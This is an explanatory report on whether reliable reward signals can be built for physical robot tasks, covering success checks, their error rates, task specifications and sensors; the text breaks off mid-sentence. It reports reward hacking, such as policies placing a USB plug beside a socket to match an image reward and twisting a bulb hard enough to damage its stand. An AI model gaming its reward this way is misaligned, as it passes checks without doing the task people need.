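# Forecasting whether reliable reward signals can be built for physical robot tasks

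## What a ground-truth reward is and why physical tasks rarely come with one

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the behavior that preceded high rewards more likely. When the task is to write a program or solve an equation, another program can often compute the reward in a fraction of a second. For a robot that folds shirts, someone first has to decide what counts as folded, and then find a sensor, a person or a trained model to check whether each shirt meets that definition. This is easy for some physical tasks, but nobody has managed it for others, so predicting what robots will learn by practice requires predicting which rewards people will be able to build.

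### One robot and one drawer

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment in *RoboReward* in which a WidowX 250, a robot arm with six joints, practised the task "Pull the drawer out" on a real drawer. The arm's policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does, was a neural network that took in images and put out movements. The team had already trained it on a public collection of robot demonstrations. An episode is one attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or a time limit, here 70 steps. Before any practice, the policy opened the drawer in 10% of tests.

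At the end of each episode a person gave a reward of 1 if the drawer was open and 0 if it was not. This is a sparse reward, one that comes only at success or failure. The training algorithm tries to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1 that Lee and colleagues set to 0.97. At the start of an episode, opening the drawer after 30 steps is worth 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40, and opening it at the end is worth about 0.12. So the algorithm favours quick successes, and it can estimate how promising an early movement is long before the drawer moves. After 6,000 steps of practice, or at least about 85 episodes, the policy opened the drawer in 90% of tests.

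A sparse reward was enough because the policy already succeeded one time in ten. If a policy never opens the drawer, every reward is zero, and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one movement over another. The usual remedy is a dense reward, which scores progress at every step, for example by the distance the drawer has moved. However, this requires measuring that distance throughout the episode, and a reward for partial progress can reinforce behaviour that never finishes the task.

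### Code, simulators and real robots

A ground-truth reward is a training signal that depends on whether the task was actually done, rather than on a prediction or impression of whether it was. Such a signal is much harder to get in some settings than in others.

For code, a programmer writes unit tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. If the tests pass, the reward is 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and extends it to mathematics, formal logic, database look-ups and games. It claims that a fixed checking program avoids the errors of a learned judge and fails only when an incorrect solution passes weak tests. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic checkers for mathematics, points out that such a checker extracts an answer from a text, tidies its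 format and compares it with a reference. It can therefore also reject a right answer written in an unfamiliar form. Because the checker and the thing it checks are both data on a computer, a programmer who suspects a mistake can rerun the check as often as needed.

A physics simulator comes close to this for physical tasks. It computes where every object is, so a program can read off how far a drawer has slid. These exact positions, along with exact contacts and forces, are called privileged state, which a real robot has to estimate. In *ManiSkill* (2021), a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a drawer counts as open if it reaches 90% of its range and then stays still for a while, all within 200 steps, whether the robot pulls it by the handle or the side. *ManiSkill2* (2023) uses the same 90% threshold. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024) requires full extension, so a drawer at 95% would fail there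 but meet the ManiSkill threshold. All three are still ground-truth rewards, because once people have chosen the threshold, a program checks it against the simulator's exact state.

A real drawer has no such number attached. The robot has cameras, angle sensors in its joints and perhaps touch sensors in its fingers, but each gives only partial information. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a gripper can close without securing the object, and that an image may show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contacts uncertain. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a model to predict rewards from images, acknowledges that two identical images get the same reward even if something relevant but out of view differs between them. A camera facing the front panel head-on might produce nearly the same image of a closed drawer and of one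 that is open by a centimetre. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) makes the general point that every check on the physical world relies on an instrument and is only as good as that instrument.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, concludes that true-or-false tests on the final state stay confined to simulation because they need the object's exact position. This seems right as a description of common practice, but physical tasks can have ground-truth rewards. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the researchers wrote a success criterion by hand for a real robot putting a lid on a pot and used it as the ground truth. Somebody could also attach a position sensor to the drawer. But physical tasks seldom come with a ground-truth reward, and the work of adding one starts again with each new task.

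The human reward in the drawer experiment is a borderline case of ground truth, because a human verdict is, strictly speaking, an impression. Hardly anyone would misjudge whether a drawer is open, so Lee and colleagues reasonably treat the human reward as an oracle. But two people may disagree about whether a robot has done a task like "fold the shirt neatly", and then it is much less clear that there is a truth for the reward to match.

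### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A success check is whatever decides whether an episode succeeded. It can be a sensor reading, a program, a person or a trained model. It can accept a failure (a false positive) or reject a success (a false negative). Suppose the untrained policy, which succeeds 10% of the time, makes 100 attempts at the drawer, and the check misjudges one in ten successes and one in ten failures.

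| | Check accepts, reward 1 | Check rejects, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Drawer open** (10 attempts) | 9 true positives | 1 false negative: the drawer came open and the robot gets no reward |
| **Drawer closed** (90 attempts) | 9 false positives: the gripper missed the handle and the robot gets a reward anyway | 81 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of failures that the check accepts, here 9 out of 90. The false negative rate is the share of successes that it rejects, here 1 out of 10. Both rates are 10%, but half of the 18 rewards went to failures. Once the policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, the same check gives 82 rewards, and only one of them is wrong. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases. A useless check that rejected every attempt would also be 90% accurate on the first 100 attempts. A forecaster can therefore learn very little about a success check from its accuracy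 alone, and should ask for both error rates.

Both errors occurred with the real drawer. Lee and colleagues also trained with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model that takes in video and text and that the company had trained on robot data. The model scored each episode from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 to an episode in which the gripper collapsed to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. When the researchers asked for a detailed description of the first video, the model described fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the whole box backwards, none of which was clearly visible. Dragging the box would not have been a success either. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which includes its own drawer task, explicitly does not count moving the whole cabinet.

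These are the mistakes of one model on a few videos, and newer judges do better. *TOPReward* (2026) reports a 0.965 chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, based on 279 robot episodes, 150 of them successes. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The 0.965 shows good ranking, but it doesn't determine the two error rates, which depend on the cutoff between a pass and a fail.

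### Three questions that sound like one

"Can this task have a reliable reward?" could mean at least three things.

The question could be whether anyone can measure success at all. For the drawer the answer is clearly yes, since success is a distance. Success is harder to measure in other tasks. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to wash a cup, which may make every motion as planned and still leave the cup dirty. Cleanliness needs its own observable criterion, and a sensor has nothing to check until someone supplies one.

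The question could also be whether anyone can measure success well enough to train on, which is a lower bar than measuring it perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, requires only that the reward be reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task. On the drawer task, training with the human reward raised the policy's success rate from 10% to 90%, compared with 80% for Lee and colleagues' own reward model and 45% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 90% and 80% is only two trials and could easily be luck. The drop to 45% is too big to be luck, but even Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 improved the policy. On a second task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it raised the success rate only from 5% to 10%, while the human reward raised it to 75%. Similarly, in the lid-on-pot experiment, an off-the-shelf model with frequent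 false positives trained a clearly weaker policy, while a judge whose instructions the researchers had tuned using demonstrations did about as well as the hand-written criterion.

What counts as "well enough" also depends on how the check is used. Wan and colleagues observe that a check can be good enough to rank finished policies, where its mistakes tend to average out, but still be unfit as a training reward.

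The last reading is whether people can measure success with little money or effort across many places and tasks. A clear definition of success may not help with this. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) cites earlier work on rewards that are "clearly defined but costly to evaluate", such as those in molecular design, where scoring one candidate can take a heavy simulation or a laboratory experiment. In robotics, evaluation often requires human labour. Zhang and Anwar, robotics researchers at the University of Southern California, argue that human labelling cannot keep pace with the variety of real environments. Learned judges are much cheaper to run, but their quality varies from place to place. When Lee and colleagues tested their best reward model on robot videos from many laboratories, its average error on the five-point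 scale was 0.1 points for one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.4 points for a set in which two arms handled a towel. Wan and colleagues find throughout the work they review that as verdicts become easier to obtain and more frequent, a high score is less informative about the task. This is their interpretation of the literature, not a measurement, but the drawer results fit it.

A forecast has to specify which of these readings it uses. "Drawer opening will have a reliable reward by 2028" is already true on the first reading. On the second, it came true in one laboratory, with one robot arm and a person watching. On the third, which covers any drawer in any kitchen with nobody watching, it could still turn out to be false. If one person puts the probability at 99% and another at 40%, they may be using different readings rather than disagreeing about robots.

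### Verifier's law as a first test

The best-known rule of thumb here comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a blog post from 2025. Wei starts from the observation that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to verify. The law then holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions, and the drawer does fairly well on them:

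- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is. The drawer passes, once someone has fixed the threshold.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds. It passes, since a glance is enough.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once. With a person as the check it fails. With a sensor on every drawer it passes, but then someone has to fit the sensors.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution closely. A person passes and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did not.
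- Graded reward: it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse. It passes, because a drawer can be half open.

The last condition matters more than it may seem to when the judge is a trained model. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues compared judges that gave a yes or no at the end of each episode with judges that gave a progress score. Policies trained on the progress scores did almost as well as policies trained on the simulator's ground truth, while those trained on the yes-or-no verdicts did significantly worse.

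Wei also points out that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Adding the sensor to the drawer does the same for a physical task. This is the most useful part of the post for a forecaster, because it means that money and engineering can change how verifiable a task is.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks were easy to verify and have since been solved. But Wei also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have been unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, so the law is more useful as a checklist than as a formula.

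The checklist is also too short for physical work. Wei's speed condition covers the time it takes to check a solution, but not the time a robot needs to produce one. Real attempts use up time, energy and equipment, as Gao and colleagues stress, and a failed one may break the object. Wei does remark that slow iteration has held back progress in the physical world, but none of the five conditions covers it. The conditions also leave out resetting. A program can restart from a clean copy without effort, but someone or something has to push the drawer shut before the robot can try again. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), puts this first on a rival list: the environment must be resettable, efficient and rewardable. Zhang and Anwar call resets the elephant in the room for real-world training.

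A low-noise check can follow success closely on ordinary attempts and still accept one rare kind of failure. Wan and colleagues argue that training moves the policy towards those failures, because they score as well as real successes. Researchers have measured this effect in language models, but Wan and colleagues found that nobody had yet run the equivalent test on learned judges of robot behaviour.

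## Stating a physical task as a measurable condition

People usually describe tasks as wishes: plug in the cable, fold the shirt, clean the table. A forecaster should turn the wish into a condition on observable things before looking at sensors or training algorithms, because a task that nobody can specify is unlikely to get a ground-truth reward however good the sensors become. The procedure has four steps:

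1. Name the outcome that somebody wants, rather than the motion that usually brings it about. With a cable, people want a signal at the far end, and putting the plug in the socket is only a means to that.
2. List the physical quantities that decide whether the outcome has happened, such as a distance, a force or a temperature.
3. Set a threshold for each quantity, and choose when to measure it and how long it has to hold.
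4. List the ways in which a result could meet every threshold and still be a failure. For each one, either add a condition or accept the risk.

Listing the failures usually brings up new quantities, so the process takes a few rounds. The failures that remain at the end make up the specification gap, the difference between the measured condition and the outcome people want.

### Four tasks, from one number to taste

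For the cable, a robot's reward could come directly from a circuit like a continuity tester, which sends a small current down the wire and registers whether it gets through. But a half-inserted plug may also carry current until someone nudges it. *TORL-VLA* (2026), which trains robots on tasks that depend on touch, lists partial insertion, an incompletely engaged latch and excessive gripping force as states that can look close to success. A better condition would combine several measurements, checking that the resistance stays low during a gentle tug, the latch closes, the force on the connector stays under a limit, and the signal comes out at the right socket. It would need a judgment of taste only if someone also wanted the cable routed tidily.

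The condition for opening a drawer also starts with one number, the distance the drawer has slid. The right threshold depends on what the drawer is for, since removing a large tray requires a wider opening than removing a fork. The cabinet must also stay where it was, the contents must not spill, and the drawer must not roll shut again. Few of these conditions are a matter of taste. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026), a tool for checking simulated robots against written specifications, gives a similar list for putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. It sets a condition on the drawer's position and limits every contact force on the robot to 140 newtons and the twisting force commanded at the wrist to 12 newton-metres.

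Whether a shirt is well folded is partly a matter of taste, but a single number, coverage, is a good measure of how well a garment is spread out. Coverage is the visible area divided by the largest area the garment can show. *A Dataset and Benchmark for Robotic Cloth Unfolding Grasp Selection* (2025) reports that it generally agrees with people's impression of well-unfolded cloth. For folding, *DexGarmentLab* (2025), a garment simulator, counts a pair of trousers as folded if more than 85% of its area lies inside a set boundary. *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (2025) compares the outline of the real cloth with that of a person's fold, and requires the overlap to exceed 80% of the total area the two outlines cover together. Both tests could pass a wrinkled shirt, because wrinkles hardly change an outline.

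In *ClothDojo*, another simulator, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead combine five measurements into a score: how much the area has shrunk, how flat the bundle is, how rectangular its top is, how much the material overlaps and how close it lies to the table. They fitted the weights to distinguish folds finished by people from unfinished robot attempts. On garments left out of the fitting, the score had a balanced accuracy of 85.4%, meaning its false positive and false negative rates averaged 14.6%. The simulator gives the position of every point on the cloth, so better cameras would not remove these errors.

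Other researchers leave the last step to people. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tests for real robots, requires folded pants to be "compact, stable, and visually regular". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFolDeX*, have at least two people rate each fold from 0 to 5 for neatness, and record a score only if the raters agree. One policy, which started from flattened shirts, completed the fold in 100% of trials, but its folds mostly got the lowest rating above zero. So a robot can meet a yes-or-no folding condition every time and still produce shirts that few people would call neat. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a combined score:

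score = 35 × neatness + 35 × success rate + 30 × share of the allowed time left over

The choice of weights is also subjective and can change the ranking. Separate policies for each type of garment succeeded slightly more often than one policy trained on all four types (82.5% against 80.75%), but the single policy had the higher combined score (75.6 against 71.7).

Cleaning a surface can be scored by how much of a stain the robot removes. *Push-Wiper* (2026) counts the stain pixels in a camera image before and after wiping and uses the percentage reduction as the score. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot wiped up soy sauce, and the program controlling it measured 0 cm² of residue in two trials. In runs with paper towels, the robot removed the stain but left some sheets behind, and once a flat wet scrap, which the researchers cleared up with supervised scripts.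 A condition that covers only the stain would pass a table with paper still on it.

Hospitals have found it hard to check whether surfaces are free of germs. In *Effectiveness of visual inspection compared with non-microbiologic methods*, Snyder, Holyoak and colleagues (2013) checked 290 surfaces in freshly cleaned rooms in four ways. They classed 72% of the surfaces as clean by growing bacteria from swabs, 66% by testing for ATP (a molecule found in all living cells), 57% by eye, and 49% by checking whether the cleaners had wiped off a fluorescent mark. If the culture results are taken as correct, inspection by eye passed 48% of the dirty surfaces and failed 40% of the clean ones, while the ATP test passed 56% and failed 30%. The two error rates add up to 88% for inspection by eye and 86% for the ATP test, compared with 100% for a coin toss, so neither method did much better than chance.

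These methods give partly different results because they measure different things: visible dirt, wiping, organic residue and live bacteria. *The role of ATP bioluminescence in monitoring surface hygiene in hospital settings* (Kotsiou, Gouta and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that ATP readings also vary with the detector and the surface material, and that there is no standard threshold. The right measure depends on what the surface is used for. For a dinner table, the people who eat there decide whether it is clean enough, and they may care about streaks and smell.

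### Which quantities have an instrument

| Quantity | Is there a direct instrument? | What usually stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes, if someone attaches a sensor or markers to the object | An estimate from camera images, or the position of the gripper |
| Angle | Yes: an encoder on the hinge, or a tilt sensor | The robot's own joint angles, or a camera estimate |
| Force | Yes: a force sensor in the wrist or under the object | Motor current |
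| Contact | Only where someone has fitted a touch sensor | How far the gripper has closed, or how close two objects look |
| Mass | Yes: a scale | Force on the wrist during a lift, or the visible fill level |
| Temperature | Yes: a probe, or a thermal camera for surfaces | Heater setting and time |
| Electrical continuity | Yes: a continuity tester | How deep the plug sits, or a click |
| Elapsed time | Yes: a clock | Number of control steps |
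| Damage | No general one | Limits on force, tilt and temperature, or inspection by eye |
| Cleanliness | Only for particular kinds of dirt | Stain pixels, or an ATP reading |
| Human satisfaction | No | Ratings, or a formula fitted to rated examples |

A "yes" in this table means that someone can buy the instrument, though it may be awkward to install. In *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025), a simulated grasp succeeds if the wrist is within 20 cm of the object and the gripper touches the object for about a second. On the real robot, the researchers judged grasps by eye because distance and contact were hard to measure automatically.

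Damage is difficult even with privileged state. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give each simulated object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when force, temperature or contact with liquid passes a limit. For forces the rule is:

damage per step = rate × max(load − limit, 0)

The load is a weighted sum of the contact forces, and users can set the limit and the rate for each object. The estimate is useful but depends on someone knowing how much load an egg can withstand.

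### How people choose thresholds

Mensah and Kress-Gazit observe that researchers typically set thresholds by hand, and the published values look hand-picked. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) requires a robot hand to lift a bottle to 25 cm, drop a ball within 5 cm of the centre of a cup, and turn a light bulb through more than a full circle. The world-model paper counts an object as placed if it is within 10 cm of its target, while a standard simulated task with two mugs and two plates allows less than 3 cm.

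Small differences in the success condition can change how a robot is judged. On the two-mug task, Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that one policy failed 5 of its 50 attempts, each time by less than 4 mm and with both mugs resting on their plates. Counting these attempts as successes raises its score from 90% to 100%, the same as another policy that had looked better. On another task, two robots each left a pudding just inside a basket, but one passed by 0.056 mm and the other failed by 14.9 mm.

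Their tool makes such cases visible by computing a margin, which is positive if the condition holds and negative if it doesn't. For a mug that must be within 30 mm of the plate's centre, the margin is 30 mm minus the actual distance. Margins combine by taking the smallest:

margin(A and B) = min(margin of A, margin of B)

margin(A holds for 1 second) = smallest margin of A during that second

If many attempts have margins close to zero, a measurement error of a few millimetres will flip their rewards. A forecaster should then either look for a better threshold or expect to need a very accurate sensor.

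Some researchers choose their limits less arbitrarily. Huang and colleagues based theirs for flattening a garment on 890 results that human experts produced on 182 garments, using the median plus an allowance for the spread. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, accept a safety threshold only if it comes from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark. This stops researchers from choosing a threshold just because their own robot meets it. Two papers can still cite the same source for different limits. Fan and colleagues cap contact force at 200 newtons and Mensah and Kress-Gazit cap it at 140, both citing the same international standard for robots that work alongside people.

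### What the condition leaves out

Goal conditions usually omit side effects, damage and durability. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot told to move a coffee can onto a plate while the can is propping up a bottle. The robot moves the can and the bottle falls, but the goal condition still holds. Across 97 simulated tasks, four policies reached the goal in 34% of attempts but did so safely in only 10%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. The researchers built every task around a tempting unsafe shortcut, so these figures don't estimate how often robots succeed unsafely in ordinary work. In ordinary simulated kitchen tasks, Fan and colleagues found that 38% to 56% of successful runs, depending on the policy, broke at least one safety condition.

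These percentages also depend on the second set of thresholds. On a task that involved switching on a stove, Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that the force exceeded 140 newtons in 42 of one policy's 49 successes, always while a finger was pressing the button. They then applied a looser rule to the same 49 successes, allowing up to 280 newtons as long as the force dropped below 140 within half a second, and only 15 violated it.

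A measurable condition can fail to detect damage, as in the light bulb task. Yu and colleagues' condition covers the rotation of the bulb but not the force on its stand. One of the methods they compared succeeded in 99.8% of simulated attempts by twisting abnormally hard. On the real robot, it pulled the stand off the table and succeeded in only three of eight trials.

Checking durability requires choosing when to measure. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took 47 successful runs of the two-mug task and let the policy continue for one more second. The goal condition held for the whole second in only 16. In one run, the mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, which then lifted it again. Luo and colleagues hold the robot still for five seconds after each success to see whether anything slides, tips or rolls away. This is long enough to catch an orange bouncing off a plate, but detecting a glued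 joint that fails a week later would require a much longer wait.

Adding conditions can help close the gap, but some conditions suit only certain tasks. A limit on tilt makes sense for a full cup but would forbid putting a bottle in a wine rack, so Fan and colleagues switch conditions on and off according to the type of task. Extra conditions also make the reward rarer. If the reward required safe success, Luo and colleagues' policies would earn it in about one of every ten attempts instead of one in three. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) records safety separately from success, which gives four possible outcomes and distinguishes a robot that harmlessly gives up from one that fails and breaks something.

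### Tasks with several stages

The final state of a long task may not show whether the robot completed it. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao et al., 2026) uses the example of storing an object in a drawer, where the robot has to open the drawer, put the object in and close it. A robot that closes an empty drawer produces almost the same final image as one that stored the object. The check therefore has to record that the object went in while the drawer was open, or someone has to reopen the drawer and look.

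The order of steps can matter even when the robot completes them all. The coffee can and the plate are fine if the robot moves the bottle first, so Luo and colleagues check whether the bottle becomes safe before the can starts to move. Learned judges can be poor at checking order. Chen and colleagues took 180 correct demonstrations and swapped some of the steps in each. An earlier reward model scored the correct version higher in only 55% of pairs, compared with 90% for their own model, which had a memory and was trained on shuffled demonstrations. But an order check can be too strict. Someone laying a table can put down the fork or the plate first, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training may penalise valid alternative orders and recoveries from mistakes.

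Early results also have to last through the later stages of a task. In one of Chen and colleagues' real tasks, the robot stacks three cups and then moves them to a basket, and it succeeds only if the stack is still stable inside the basket. *LLM4Robot-Bench* similarly requires a robot to lift a piece of jelly, return it and release it without damaging it at any point. *ManipScope* (2026) combines in one label whether the robot handled the right object, reached the physical goal, kept to the constraints and followed any required order of actions. The label should also specify how to count retries. Gao and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt, and they want evaluations to state the time limit and any human help as well.

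Checking every stage of a task catches more failures but also rejects more successful attempts. Suppose a task has five stages, each with a check that has a 5% false negative rate. If the errors are independent, a perfect attempt passes all five checks with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so about 23% of real successes go unrewarded. It may be better to check only the final state and any stages whose results can't be seen in it, such as the object going into the drawer.

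## Sensors that can confirm success in manipulation

Once a task has a measurable condition for success, it needs a sensor that can measure that condition at the end of every attempt. A few sensors detect the outcome itself, such as a circuit that closes when a robot plugs in a cable. Most detect something that usually accompanies the outcome, such as the gripper's position or the scene's appearance, and a program has to infer success from that. Each inference can introduce an error, so it generally makes sense to try the most direct sensor first.

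### Electrical continuity

Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, trained a robot arm to insert three connectors: a USB plug, a D-Sub connector with several pins to align, and the Model-E, a waterproof industrial connector. The arm had to line up each plug very precisely, since errors of 1 mm could make it fail consistently, and then push hard enough to overcome friction. For the USB plug, the reward came from the connection:

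r = 1 if the connection is live and transmitting

r = 0 otherwise

Schoettler and colleagues call this "the exact true reward for the task of connecting a cable". It requires no camera, no estimate of the plug's position and no human judgment. A half-inserted plug might still trigger the reward, but the fault would be in how success was defined, not in the sensor.

The team trained several policies on this signal and tested each 25 times. They compared the policies with a fixed controller that moves the plug towards the socket's known position. Some policies learned from scratch, one also had human demonstrations, and others learned a correction to add to the fixed controller's movements. SAC and TD3 are two standard training algorithms.

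| Method for the USB plug | Success, socket position exact | Success, socket position off by up to 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, no learning | 100% | 60% |
| Learning from scratch, SAC | 16% | 8% |
| Learning from scratch, TD3 | 44% | 28% |
| Learning with demonstrations | 100% | 32% |
| Fixed controller plus learned correction, SAC | 88% | 84% |
| Fixed controller plus learned correction, TD3 | 100% | 36% |

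When the controller has the socket's exact position, there is nothing left to learn, but the reward proved useful when the position was slightly wrong. The SAC correction then succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%), compared with 15 of 25 (60%) for the controller alone. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the gain. A correction trained on a hand-designed reward, which combined the distance to the socket with the measured force, also reached 84%, so the much simpler USB signal worked just as well in this test.

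Schoettler and colleagues write that all methods achieved very high success rates with the sparse reward, but their table shows that the two policies trained from scratch did badly. The signal was correct, but, as with the drawer, a sparse reward helps little until the policy sometimes succeeds.

Another set of runs in the experiment used a less direct check, rewarding pixel-by-pixel similarity between the camera image and a picture of the inserted plug. Some policies learned to move the plug down in front of the socket or behind it, where the image roughly matched the picture but the USB signal would have stayed at zero. This is reward hacking, which means learning behaviour that scores well on the reward without doing the intended task.

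USB was the only one of the three connections the team could detect automatically, so only the USB connector could have this reward. This is probably because a USB device signals the computer once it has power, whereas the other two connectors are only metal contacts unless someone runs a circuit through them. Adding a test circuit makes sense for a factory that inserts the same connector thousands of times a day, and Schoettler and colleagues note that many manufacturing systems can naturally supply a signal that the connection is made. In a home, the check would work for devices that already report a connection, such as a phone that starts charging, but not for a garden hose, which has no electrical contacts.

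### Joint encoders and gripper width

A robot can compute its gripper's position from its joint angles, which encoders measure. *Learning on the Job* (Nair, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used this position to judge about 70,000 attempts to insert 50 different connectors, most of which had no live signal. Before data collection with each connector, a person positioned the arm by hand, and a calibration procedure recorded its pose. A program could then calculate the plug's position relative to the socket and determine whether the plug had gone in.

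The method works for far more connectors than a test circuit does, but someone has to repeat the calibration for each one. Encoders also measure the position of the gripper rather than the object it holds, so the method failed when a connector came loose in the gripper. The team discarded the data by hand.

For grasping, the simplest check is whether the fingers have closed completely, since an object between them keeps them apart. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, found that this works for large objects but can miss small or thin ones. Its reliability also depends on how well the gripper is made. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a competition robot with three tools for picking up parts. On the general-purpose gripper, the width of the opening was a good enough check. On the suction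 tool, the team measured air pressure, which drops when an object seals the cup. On the precision gripper, the materials were too flexible and the 3D-printed parts too inexact for the width to be reliable, so the robot held the gripper tip in front of a table tennis racket and a program checked the colour in a camera image. The team remarks that a better-made gripper would not have needed the camera.

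Levine and colleagues dealt with thin objects by adding a second test. The robot took a picture of the bin with its arm out of the way, tried to drop whatever it was holding, and took another picture. If the two pictures differed, the robot had been holding something.

This kind of check made possible one of the largest early experiments in real-world reinforcement learning. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven robot arms at Google practise grasping for about 800 robot hours over four months, collecting 580,000 attempts. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the episode, which the system checked by image subtraction after the drop. People swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots alone at night and at weekends. The final policy succeeded in 96% of 714 attempts on objects it had never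 practised with.

The check was easy because any object counted as a success, and dropping it back into the bin both confirmed the grasp and prepared the next attempt. The same two pictures would not have been enough if the robot had needed to pick out a particular object or avoid crushing it.

*Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (Nakahara, Buvailik and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in an automatic grasp check. A robot with a four-fingered hand made 10,000 attempts to grasp one of 200 objects, lift it 10 cm and hold it for three seconds. A program found the object in a camera image, used a depth reading to estimate its height, and counted the attempt as a success if the object had risen at least 5 cm. If the program couldn't find the object, for example because the hand was hiding it, a simpler model guessed the result from the finger positions.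 The researchers then checked the images themselves.

| | Program accepts | Program rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Object really held** (4,712 attempts) | 4,361 | 351 |
| **Object not held** (5,288 attempts) | 415 | 4,873 |

The false positive rate was 7.8% and the false negative rate was 7.4%. These rates are surprisingly high for such a simple condition, and they were measured in a controlled laboratory with a calibrated camera.

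A detector trained on the corrected labels did much better. Using joint readings alone, it matched the human verdicts in 97.75% of attempts on objects left out of its training, compared with 92.34% for the original program. Joint readings help show whether the hand is holding something because an object stops the fingers short of the angles the controller commanded. Adding touch, sound and the external camera raised agreement to 99.14%. The joint readings, which come from the hand itself, were the best single source of information about the grasp. A detector of this kind should keep working if someone moves the robot to another table, though a different hand would probably need new training data.

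### Force and touch

A force sensor in the wrist measures how hard the robot is pushing or twisting. Its readings drift and also depend on the arm's position, so Schoettler and colleagues recalibrated theirs before every attempt. A larger problem is that success and failure can produce the same force. A plug pushes back both when it is jammed against the rim of a socket and when it is fully inserted. The hand-designed reward used by Schoettler and colleagues penalised downward force until a distance measurement indicated that the plug was in, then rewarded it. Force is therefore most useful as one part of a check, or as a limit on what the robot may do. Force sensors work well outside a laboratory.

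Touch sensors in the fingertips are more local. The simplest kind detects only whether there is contact. In *TANDEM* (2022), a robot finger identified shapes by touch, moving around them in 5 mm steps, and its sensor gave a wrong signal about 0.3% to 0.5% of the time. *TANDEM3D* (2022), which used the same type of finger on three-dimensional objects, reports false contacts in about 0.1% of time steps and an error of 1 to 2 mm in the location of real ones.

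Even these low error rates can matter, because a robot takes many readings. In simulation, raising the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% cut the accuracy of one shape-recognition method in *TANDEM* from 91% to 75%, because a single false contact could leave the finger circling an empty spot. The accuracy of a method trained with noisy readings fell only from 96% to 95%.

A reward can have the same problem. Suppose a check gives a reward as soon as the sensor reports contact, and an episode lasts 30 seconds with ten readings a second. With a false contact rate of 0.1% and independent errors, the probability of at least one false contact is:

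1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

The robot would be rewarded in about a quarter of the episodes in which it touched nothing. Requiring three contact readings in a row would make these false rewards very rare, unless the errors came from a persistent fault such as a stuck sensor.

Touch sensing also adds less when the joints already give good information. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Miller, McInroe and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study, suggests that explicit touch readings matter when joint errors don't reflect what is happening. Its examples include very light objects, objects that move independently of the hand (such as a bouncing ball, which spends much of its time away from the hand), and several simultaneous contacts.

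Nakahara and colleagues tried to predict, before lifting an object, whether a grasp would hold. Adding touch sensing raised accuracy from 79.6% to 83.6%. After the lift, joint readings alone gave 97.75% accuracy. Making a test movement and observing the result improved accuracy much more than adding touch sensing did, which is useful to know when designing a success check.

Touch may be more valuable for telling a robot how an attempt is going. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TaRL*, trained a model to estimate progress from the way soft fingertip sensors deform. In recordings of successful attempts, the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in failed attempts it stays at 0. Training then adds the estimate to the ordinary reward:

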